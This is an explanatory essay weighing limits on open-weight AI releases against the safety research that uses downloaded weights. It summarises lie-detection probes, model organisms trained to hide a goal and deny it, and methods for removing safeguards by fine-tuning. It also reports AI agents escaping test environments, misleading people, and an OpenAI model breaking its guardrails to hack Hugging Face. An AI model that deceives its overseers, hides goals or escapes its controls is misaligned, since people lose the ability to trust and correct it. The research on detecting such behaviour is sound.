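# Restricting open-weight AI releases and the safety research that relies on them

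## Open weights, levels of access and the source of the conflict

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and other people use the model through a website or a programming interface. Much AI safety research uses open-weight models because the weights let researchers examine and alter the model itself. But some people in AI safety want developers to stop publishing the weights of the most capable models, because anyone planning an attack can download them too.

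The research for *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) needed weights at nearly every step. The researchers, mostly from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried to detect when a model states something it believes to be false. They used probes, small separate classifiers that take in a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while it processes an input) and score how likely the latest reply is to be a lie. They trained the probes on downloaded models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5, using 163,016 labelled transcripts.

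In one test they compared two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Both denied having a certain hidden goal, but only one had it. With the models' written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, so a reader had no basis for telling which denials were false. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. A planted goal may be easier to find than one that a model picks up by accident, but the probes also detected false answers that well-known open-weight models gave on politically sensitive subjects, which nobody had planted for the experiment.

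Other people who worry about advanced AI would put conditions on publishing such models, or end it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which a developer's freedom to publish weights depends on the safety it has demonstrated. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports that some AI safety experts predict a ban, which he thinks would be a big mistake. More than 270 organisations had signed an industry letter against early limits by August, as EconoTimes reported in *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Nor do the people most alarmed about AI all favour restriction. The pseudonymous danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, wants frontier development stopped and says that this does not require banning open weights. (The writer discloses working for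 a company that serves such models.)

### What weights are, and what "open" leaves out

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the incoming numbers with the model's weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The activations differ with every input, while the weights stay the same until someone trains the model further. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for any one fragment, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour from its weights and activations, exists because nobody can identify a behaviour by reading the weights directly.

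People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and that some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with Llama. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla also mentions a fuller release, in which a Swiss public consortium published weights, data and training code together. The missing material matters for some safety questions, because a researcher with only the weights can find out that a model lies about a subject, but will struggle to trace the lie to particular training documents and cannot repeat the training to see whether the lie comes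 back.

### From chat window to full weights

Bengio and colleagues describe the options for release as a series of levels. The table below uses their levels, with the last two merged, and their examples from February 2026.

| Level of access | What a user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the company uses the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Type requests into a website or app and read the results | Midjourney v7 |
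| Programming interface | Send requests from code, in bulk, and build the model into other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning interface | Supply further training examples and use the adapted model, whose weights the company keeps | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download the model, run it privately, read its activations, retrain it or edit it | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code | All of that, and also inspect the training data and run the training code, sometimes under licence limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |

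A chat window or an ordinary programming interface gives black-box access, which lets users send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to catch a model contradicting a document it has just read, because the evidence is in the transcript. The hidden-goal test requires more access. A fine-tuning interface might let a researcher plant the goal, if the company accepted the training examples, but the activations would stay on the company's servers. Downloading the weights gives white-box access, the ability to read and change everything inside the model. The probe requires at least the ability to read the model's internals. Structured access lets approved outsiders work on a closed model under set conditions, which can allow anything from black-box to white-box access.

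An academic group with one server can download the largest open models but may be unable to do much with them, because running them takes more hardware. The best open model that fits on a single server is ten points below the top score on the general index that Mozilla uses, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor is twenty-three points below.

### No recall, and no limit on what a holder can change

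Nobody can recall weights after publication. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still use it or post it elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never reverse that decision. The framework comes partly from Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models, so a leading supplier of open weights agrees with its critics that release is irreversible.

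The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, ban users, repair a faulty safeguard for everybody at once, or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes weights permanently gives up these controls. If it releases a corrected version, it can only hope that people who built on the flawed one install it. This permanence helps researchers, because no company can alter or retire the model halfway through a study, and another group can repeat the experiment years later on the same weights. It also limits the effect of any restriction, since a rule against future releases would not remove Qwen3.5 from the computers that already hold it.

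The other property is that whoever has the weights can study or change anything in them. A researcher builds a model organism by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new examples so that its weights change, and an attacker can remove a model's safeguards the same way with different examples. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards, many of them easy to find by searching for "uncensored". Some of the models researchers want are hard to distinguish from these, even in principle. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* lists access to "helpful-only" models, which haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests, among the benefits of open weights for safety work outside the companies. A developer who publishes weights has no dependable way to allow the research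 while preventing the misuse.

Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models take so much hardware and skill to serve and fine-tune that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The same requirements keep many researchers from using those models, so the argument lowers estimates of both the harm and the research benefit of releasing them.

The conflict also arises within single institutions. FAR.AI, the home of the lie-detection study, also hosts *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025). *Open Technical Problems* says that open weights allow more open research and testing, but warns that people can modify them arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in July 2026 that its Model Transparency team does work that requires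 weights. In the same post, it described the release of models with dangerous capabilities as a persistent and irreversible risk.

### Who publishes capable weights, and how far behind they are

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. In September 2026 Hedlin named GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The United States has suppliers too. Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model on 1 December, and Nvidia and OpenAI have published weights. Europe's best-known supplier is Mistral.

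Downloads follow a similar pattern. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, 942 million of them from Alibaba's Qwen family, and American models had 723 million. About three quarters of all the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which are far smaller than DeepSeek-R1. Automated software requests inflate the figures, especially for small models, so downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Even so, most use of open weights probably involves models well below the frontier, the highest general capability available at the time.

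AISI's July 2026 post, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, gives the most careful public estimate of how long open models take to match closed ones in cyberattack skills. It puts the delay at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. It also ran models ten times each through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model released just under seven months before it.

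The post covers only cyber skills and two open models, and AISI treats the network simulations as the weaker evidence because it has few of them. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be a little smaller. It also warned that the result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later estimate, at the upper end of the range. It uses a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open model.

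Estimates of the gap in general ability vary more. Bengio and colleagues (February 2026) put closed models' lead at less than a year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on a common index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The same method gives a lag at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The gap does not appear to be steadily closing across these selected releases.

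A lag in months also averages over very different tasks. In Amazon's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat the closed models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on a software engineering benchmark, scoring 77.9% to their roughly 71%. On a benchmark of scientific work at the command line, it scored 35.7% and GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9%. All these comparisons use publicly available closed models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer than any of the figures above.

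### Three claims about what safety research needs

"Safety research depends on open weights" can mean that the research needs some open weights, newly released ones, or frontier ones. People conflate these three claims, which require different evidence.

The claim that research needs some open weights is the easiest to support. AISI says that certain types of safety research require them, and Tse and colleagues say the same of some interpretability work. Neither claim requires the weights to be recent. In its work on deception probes, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) first reproduces an earlier result on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024, then trains probes on two Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 8 billion weights. Since nobody can take back published weights, such research could continue under a ban on every future release.

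The claim about new releases is that existing open models become outdated for safety research. Hollinsworth and colleagues took up their problem because AI agents had recently escaped their test environments and tried to mislead people, and because they expect the written reasoning of future models to become less useful for monitoring. An old model that cannot carry out a long task unaided is poorly suited to studying how agents conceal what they did during one. A small model published next year would be enough, though, if the behaviour in question appears at that size. The claim also becomes stronger over time, because a freeze on releases would hinder research little in its first months and more with each generation of closed models that had no open counterpart.

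If safety research literally needs frontier weights, open release does not now meet that need, because the leading closed models are months ahead and only their developers hold the weights. The defensible claim is that research needs models near the frontier, and the lie-detection study offers some evidence for it. Its probes worked better on larger models, a trend the group could see only because it had large models to test, though this is one method in one study. The essay on when open-weight models should not be released argues more broadly that open models at a given level of capability reduce the risk of AI takeover by helping outside researchers. But the means it lists (free fine-tuning, helpful-only versions, access to activations) are also available on small and old models, so the list supports the need for some weights better than the need for the most capable ones.

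If a government banned publishing any model more capable than those already in circulation, the ban would not affect researchers working on Llama 3.3, or those who needed next year's small models, as long as those models stayed under the capability limit. Hollinsworth and colleagues could keep using Kimi K3 but would not get its more capable successors.

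## The arguments for limiting releases and for continuing them

### The research case for release

People worried about AI were defending open weights on research grounds before most of today's open models existed. In 2021 EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, was building a language model like OpenAI's GPT-3 and planned to release its weights publicly, whereas OpenAI had kept GPT-3's private. Its members responded to safety objections in a blog post, saying they thought the first AI able to transform society might be little more than a scaled-up version of existing models. If so, researchers could study this type of AI early, while it was still fairly harmless, but only if they had access to a large model. Interpretability research required the weights, and some abilities, such as picking up a task from a few examples, became noticeable only in large models.

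The group also doubted that secrecy protected anyone. It estimated that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple such a model is to build for anyone with enough money. In its post, the group named six similar models from other organisations and argued that the most dangerous actors could get the technology anyway. The 99% is a guess, and the argument applies better to governments than to a lone attacker, who could never train a large model but can download one.

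EleutherAI's members wrote that they would not publish a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might be capable of. A quadrillion weights is about 1,500 times the size of DeepSeek-R1, and every open model released since they wrote this has been smaller. But their reason also applies to much smaller models, which can have abilities that nobody has checked.

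Two years later the AI researcher Beren Millidge went further and argued that restrictions would hurt alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) more than progress in AI capabilities. He expected alignment to come from trial and error on real models, which requires access to their weights, and he thought most of the people able to do it worked outside the leading companies. He estimated that even the largest labs had no more than about 50 people each on their interpretability and alignment teams, perhaps a few hundred in all, and that universities and hobbyists had orders of magnitude more. He accepted that lab researchers might achieve more per person, but argued that they explore fewer different ideas because they work in large teams and follow each other's work closely.

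Millidge illustrated how a ban would harm research by imagining that a 2019 decree had stopped anyone from publishing another large model. The last large open language model would have been Google's BERT. GPT-2, Llama and the image generator Stable Diffusion would all have stayed private. Researchers could still have done some work, such as probing BERT and studying image-recognition networks, but they would have lost almost all the recent interpretability work on language models, much of which used GPT-2 and Llama. They would also have lost eight months of outside experiments with training on human ratings of a model's answers, a method the big labs had kept almost to themselves until Llama appeared.

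Millidge's thought experiment is a good argument against banning all open-weight releases. It is a weaker argument against a ban with a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability above which stricter rules apply. A threshold set at, say, expert knowledge of virology would not have restricted GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a page. The thought experiment also assumes that the companies would have given outsiders no other access to their models.

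Millidge claimed that a ban would hurt alignment more than capabilities because the two kinds of work need different access to models. A company that wants a more capable model has the money to train one, and a firm building products can usually manage with an API. Alignment researchers trying to change how a model behaves need to fine-tune its weights or edit its activations. Millidge conceded that open models also speed up capabilities by bringing people into machine learning, but he thought critics overrated this effect. Neither he nor the critics he was answering had measurements of it.

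Millidge, unlike most writers on either side, stated what would change his mind. His argument held only while open models trailed those of the leading labs by a significant margin. He would oppose releases if open models overtook the labs' models, or if someone published the means to build capable agents that could escape their users and survive on the internet on their own.

Neither has clearly happened, though both are closer than they were in 2023. Kimi K3.1 Pro still trails closed models by about three months on a general index, but it has beaten two leading ones at software engineering. As for escape, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Reaching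 an outside system is much easier than surviving there unaided. But if open models follow closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, as AISI estimated, people outside the companies could soon run agents that can reach such systems too.

### The case for limits

Most of the protections that companies propose for powerful AI depend on the company keeping control of the weights. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a blog post from February 2026, argues this by reviewing the defences in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, uses classifiers (separate filters) to block answers about biological weapons, and turns away dangerous customers. Anyone can download an open model anonymously, fine-tune away the refusals and run it without the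 filters. Some of the evidence that safeguards are easy to remove comes from researchers who did so on open models they had downloaded.

The same writer had argued a year earlier that nobody has a plan for loss of control in open models. Even if Anthropic learned to control its own systems, many other people would be running open ones, some without precautions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, gave the usual answer in an exchange with the writer. He expected that by the time an open model became that dangerous, far more capable closed systems would be able to find and stop whoever was misusing it. The writer replied that this would require global surveillance, which no country could set up alone and which might itself end in tyranny. The writer also says in the post that the ability to help with bioweapons is already appearing, while the superintelligent systems that would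 defend against misuse have not yet appeared.

Even so, the writer calls open models one of humanity's most important public goods and does not support regulating them today. The argument shows that some defences would fail, but not that a restriction would work.

Another worry is that a model's abilities can grow after its release. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, did not reason at length before answering. By February 2025, researchers had published a set of about 1,000 worked examples, and anyone could cheaply fine-tune an older model on such examples to reason that way. A developer who tested the model in July could not have measured the effect of a technique that did not yet exist. Testers can try to allow for later methods, but they would have to guess how much those methods will add.

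Millidge had considered and rejected a version of this objection. He thought people would eventually find and use any ability hidden in a model, whether or not its weights were public, so the mistake was creating the ability. That may be true over decades, but over a year or two it matters that a company can restrict a closed model, but not an open one, when someone discovers a dangerous use.

The most developed argument for limiting releases comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It says people should widely share technologies with both civilian and military uses if they help defenders more than attackers, but not if they favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. It then argues that AI favours attackers in two areas, biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. An engineered virus copies itself and spreads long before anyone can develop a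 treatment. Defenders of power and water systems have to fix every vulnerability, because an attacker needs only one. Yet these systems often run software that nobody has updated in years, sometimes because operators can't interrupt the service and sometimes because the supplier has gone out of business.

Their own rule allows openness elsewhere. They note that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, holds up much better. They propose an international agreement against publishing the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as a model as capable as an expert virologist. They think publicly releasing weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than states to make bioweapons.

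Hendrycks and colleagues call it neither credible nor coherent to leave AI development and release unrestricted. They also consider a voluntary halt to development unworkable, because militaries want the abilities that would trigger the halt. They would have governments test safeguards before release but not require developers to get a licence.

Much then depends on what "expert-level" means. By their account, some AI systems without safeguards had beaten experts on numerous virology benchmarks by early 2025. If the threshold is based on benchmark scores, open models may have reached it or may soon. If it is based on practical help in a laboratory, that help has to be measured, and people could reasonably disagree about the result.

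### What attackers are doing with open models

There is now evidence from real cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using software that security testers originally wrote to probe their clients' defences. The software directs an AI model to search a network for weaknesses, learn from each failure and keep trying. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of such tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

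The resellers sell illicit access to models that an attacker would otherwise have to use under a company's supervision. Attackers can therefore get models from resellers or from open releases, and the figures do not separate the two. The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, that their activity was noisy and easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* is therefore a guide to defence for organisations that might be attacked.

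Open models are helping criminals, and people who stress the benefits of openness should admit it. It is less clear how much limiting future releases would reduce the harm. That depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. An attacker who could not download the next open model could still use the current ones or pay a reseller. A limit might matter more for the next large jump in ability than for the attacks of autumn 2026.

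### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, according to press reports, some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and other organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, responded on 24 July with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Most of it is about economics. Its signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

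The signatories' safety argument has two parts. The first is that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. The second is that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while a large community can examine open models and develop safeguards for them. The signatories compare this with open-source software, where many readers find errors that a few would miss. The comparison is imperfect because programmers can read open-source code, correct a bug and send the correction to everybody, but nobody can read or repair published weights that way.

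Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend. Anthropic was then the only frontier lab that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Amodei responded on Anthropic's website three days after the letter, as Simon Willison noted on his blog. Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated banning open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He added that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

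He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years at best, even with an effort like the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines.

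Amodei uses the word "necessarily", whereas the signatories write that openness *may* be one of the most important paths to safety, although they state without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability. Both sides could therefore be partly right. An open model that helps a security team find holes in its own network can also help a criminal find them first.

The public evidence on cyberattacks favours Amodei for now on which effect is larger. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. Martin reported that software makers were then issuing fixes at record rates and that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC reported the marked rise in attacks two months later. But Chismon's comparison covered AI of any kind, so his warning doesn't show that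 restricting open-weight releases would correct the imbalance. It does weaken the signatories' argument somewhat, because defenders who have trouble using AI safely on their own networks gain less from a wider choice of models.

Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities. He wrote that the tests should show whether open models are riskier. He thought the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He also wanted tighter controls on chips for China and action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs.

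The same test for dangerous abilities could affect open and closed models very differently. A company whose closed model fails can still release it by limiting the dangerous functions to customers it has checked, an option that developers of open weights don't have. Unless safeguards can survive fine-tuning, which Amodei thinks recent research may make possible, requiring models to pass would effectively ban the most capable open ones. Amodei has not asked for a ban, but his critics can reasonably expect one to follow if his policy is adopted and the models keep improving.

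Both camps have commercial interests. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance* reports that critics accused Anthropic of talking down open models to protect itself from cheaper competition. It adds that OpenAI is said to be still lobbying against open weights, despite its signature. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI #179 Part 2*, a newsletter on that month's AI news, that Nvidia and Microsoft want other firms' models to become cheap while keeping their own chip and office software closed. These motives don't show which claims are false, but they are a reason to check each side's claims against outside evidence, such as the NCSC's.

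### The case for waiting

In August, Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the AI safety movement, published *Open Questions On Open Weights* on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral on open weights, although supporters of open weights suspected AI safety advocates of leading the campaign against them. He knew of no organisation that had made the issue a centrepiece of its activism, but admitted that he might have missed one. A few had proposed policies that would in practice rule out open weights, but they presented this as collateral damage.

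In 2023 Millidge described a very different movement, in which many alignment researchers were pressing labs not to publish and lobbying governments to crack down. Neither writer counted how many people held each view. Opinion may have changed in three years, or people may have kept their opinion and stopped campaigning on it. Alexander's own position is an example of the second, since he doubts that open weights can last in the long run but does not want to spend effort on banning them now.

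His reason is that voters resist paying to prevent a disaster but demand action after a small one, so people worried about AI should save their influence for dangers that would come without a smaller disaster first. A takeover by a superintelligent AI is such a danger, since a clever enough system would hide its intentions until it was ready to act. Criminal hacking with open models, by contrast, would cause billions of dollars in damage, people would notice, and governments would respond well before the internet collapsed.

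Alexander spends more time on bioterrorism, which is the harder case. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia have a median death toll of zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier, and he expects that two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax letter would be enough to bring on a ban. He raises the strongest objection himself, which is that attempts are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. But he thinks AI will also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking will alarm governments in any case.

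Alexander's argument doesn't account for releases being irreversible. A ban adopted after the first attack would stop later releases, but the model used in the attack would remain on thousands of computers, along with everything else published while governments waited. If fine-tuning can bring out new abilities in those models, they could become more dangerous after the ban. Waiting works only if the first open model to cause public alarm is still far from being able to cause a catastrophe. He thinks it will be, and the long record of failed bioterrorism gives him some support, but almost none of the people who tried had capable AI.

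His theory about warnings has had one partial test. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its guardrails and hacked Hugging Face. Alexander cites the incident as an example of how people ignore threats and then react. Mowshowitz drew the opposite lesson, that the weak reaction made governments more likely to do nothing serious until a catastrophe happened. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had permanently deactivated the model, which nobody could have done if its weights had been public.

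### Who asks for what

Most of the people and groups discussed so far hold positions between the extremes. The table orders their positions from most to least restrictive, according to what each would mean for a new open model more capable than any before it.

| Position | Held by | What it would mean for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training of the most powerful general systems | PauseAI | Nobody would train it |
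| Forbid publication above a capability threshold | Hendrycks and colleagues | Its developer could not publish the weights if, for example, it matched an expert virologist |
| Let freedom to publish depend on demonstrated safety | *Beyond the Binary* | A risk assessment would decide how openly to release it |
| Test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed | Amodei, for Anthropic | Release would depend on the tests |
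| Allow releases now and expect a ban later | Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | Its developer could publish it until a disaster changed the law |
| Avoid premature restrictions | Signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* | Its developer could publish it |

Nobody in the table wants to ban all open weights, and almost nobody opposes all restrictions. The letter's signatories object to "premature" restrictions but accept protections tied to demonstrated harms. Mowshowitz belongs near the threshold position. He thinks open weights at the frontier are unsafe and that nothing can fix this, but he accepts openness below some level of capability and admits that the safe level has turned out higher than he expected.

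Fear of human extinction from AI is a poor predictor of how much someone wants to restrict open-weight releases. The programmer who blogs as antirez thinks AI could cause extinction, but he sees the danger in a few chief executives who lack the background or legitimacy for the decisions they make, not in open models. Similarly, danielms would stop frontier development but not ban open weights.

The campaign groups that openness advocates often suspect have mostly demanded things other than limits on open releases. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed halting the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In its newer statement, it asks for a treaty pausing the training of "the most powerful general AI systems". It no longer uses the word "temporary", which some readers had taken as a forecast of a short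 pause. Both demands concern training and apply to open and closed models alike.

Read literally, though, the 2024 proposal would have reduced the supply of open models more than any rule on publishing weights. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and the larger recent Qwen models are all more capable than the original GPT-4, so nobody would have been allowed to train them. This is the collateral damage Alexander had in mind. A training pause would deprive researchers of next year's open models, even if PauseAI has no objection to publishing weights. But it would also stop closed models from advancing, so the old open ones would go out of date more slowly.

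Malo Bourgon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on extinction risk from advanced AI, addressed the question more directly when he spoke to Canadian members of parliament. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he said developers should be able to build models that help discover drugs, then asked whether a model that might also help someone create an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon should be open-source. He thought there should probably be some framework for access to such models. His position implies a threshold for restricting access, but he did not specify where it should be.

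ControlAI campaigns on superintelligence. Its profile of its US executive director, *Connor Leahy*, describes his work as policy on the threat from superintelligent AI and contains no demand about open weights. People connect ControlAI with open weights only because of his career.

### Connor Leahy and the charge of inconsistency

Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, whose 2021 post opened this argument and cites his writing on how language models could damage public debate. He later founded Conjecture, an AI safety company that keeps much of its research secret, and then moved to ControlAI. He seems to have changed his mind, since he used to give language models away and now warns governments about them.

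When critics of Conjecture wrote that the company marked a change in Leahy's beliefs about open-sourcing, he replied that EleutherAI, at least while he led it, had never believed in releasing everything. He said it had released particular models of a particular size for particular reasons, would not publish anything that advanced the frontier, and had delayed or withheld some discoveries because they seemed dangerous. The critics removed that claim and added an account of EleutherAI's approach.

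The 2021 post supports Leahy on the main point. Years before his policy work, it ruled out publishing a model of unprecedented size, and its case for release relied heavily on GPT-3 already existing. The tone has changed, since the post called efforts to limit the availability of language models misguided. But a person can think it safe to copy a model that others already have while thinking it unsafe to publish one that goes beyond it. Leahy was answering critics of Conjecture, so his reply does not show what he now thinks a law on open weights should contain.

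A similar accusation could be made against many safety researchers who never released a model. They experiment on Llama or Qwen, publish the results, and then support limits on the next model. Adam Thierer made a related charge in July 2026, saying that AI lab employees who would welcome a global pause are hypocrites unless they resign. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, replied that by this reasoning anyone who wants world peace should disarm first. Mowshowitz quoted both and took Eth's side.

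Researchers who use published weights have a better defence than the lab employees. An employee's work helps produce the next model, whereas a researcher who downloads Llama 3.3 gives attackers nothing new, because they could already download it. If every safety researcher refused to use open models, the risk from those models would be the same and the world would know less about them. Using weights that nobody can withdraw therefore doesn't commit anyone to supporting the next release, which would add a new risk and needs its own justification.

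The defense that a model was already public does not cover researchers who fine-tune it to remove its safeguards and then upload the result, because they have released something new. Research use may also slightly encourage further releases, since a developer can point to papers built on its models as a reason to publish more. However, one laboratory's choice of model is unlikely to decide whether a large company releases that model's successor.

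The charge is stronger against what researchers say about the downsides of limiting releases. A researcher who says a limit would not harm safety research, while planning five years of experiments on models it would keep private, is being inconsistent, or at least has not thought it through. So is one who opposed an earlier release, built a career on the released model, and still argues as if the release had brought no benefit. That researcher might have been right to oppose it, because it could have done great harm, and a bad decision can still turn out well. But they should count the benefit when judging the next release.

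Millidge's imaginary ban suggests a fair test for researchers who now support a limit. They can ask whether that limit, if adopted in 2019, would have kept the models behind their own results private. A threshold at expert-level virology would not have kept GPT-2 private. PauseAI's 2024 line at GPT-4 would have kept Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 private, so a researcher who supports that line has to argue that the pause would be worth losing the experiments on those models.

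## Which safety experiments need a model's weights

Some safety experiments need only a chat window, while others require the weights. Much of the argument is about experiments in between, which involve retraining a model or inspecting its internals. The developer of a closed model could allow these through an interface it controls, but the interfaces developers have offered have been very limited.

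### How researchers used weights up to 2024

The most detailed count of what people do with open weights covers research in general, not just safety. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. For each family, it took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named the family in the title or abstract, and kept those whose research had needed the weights. This left 258 entries covering 242 papers, because some appeared under more than one family. For comparison, the study also collected 137 papers that used closed models.

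Researchers with closed models almost always just prompted them, which requires only black-box access. Only eight of the 137 papers involved fine-tuning a model, and Miller and colleagues found those by searching specifically for them. Researchers with open models also used them in seven other ways.

| Use | Share of the 258 entries | Does it require weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Mostly |
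| Examination of weights, activations or other internals | 27% | Mostly |
| Compression, to make a model cheaper to run | 27% | Yes |
| Other modifications, such as editing single layers | 16% | Yes |
| Continued pretraining on large amounts of new text | 8% | Yes |
| Combination with another model | 8% | Yes |
| Testing on different hardware | 1% | Yes |
| Prompting | Not counted | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one paper can use a model in several ways. They don't measure how much research would stop without open weights, since the study left out papers that only prompted an open model. The sample ends in 2024, and a paper that improved GPT-2's Spanish counts as much as one about deception. Several uses that strictly require weights, such as compression, are not central to most safety work.

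Safety researchers rely mainly on fine-tuning and examination, the two uses that only "mostly" require weights. Researchers can do some of this work without weights through interfaces like OpenAI's, which Miller and colleagues used as their standard of comparison. In June 2025, OpenAI's interface accepted up to 512 megabytes of training data, let users choose among three training methods and adjust a few settings, and reported a few measures of progress. It did not show the model's internals. Researchers could not have used it for most of the papers that fine-tuned or examined an open model. OpenAI also halved the data limit during Miller and colleagues' study, which is a problem for anyone planning several years of work on the interface.

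### What prompting can find out

Researchers can prompt a model to test whether it refuses dangerous requests or flatters its users. Prompting can even compete with methods that examine the model's internals, such as probes. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* compared ways to detect false answers that two Qwen3 models gave on subjects their training had censored. The simplest was to show a model its own answer as if it were another model's and ask whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking GPT-4.1 mini, which does not have the same censorship. It beat a probe on the larger Qwen3 model and roughly tied with one on the smaller, though the probe took less compute.

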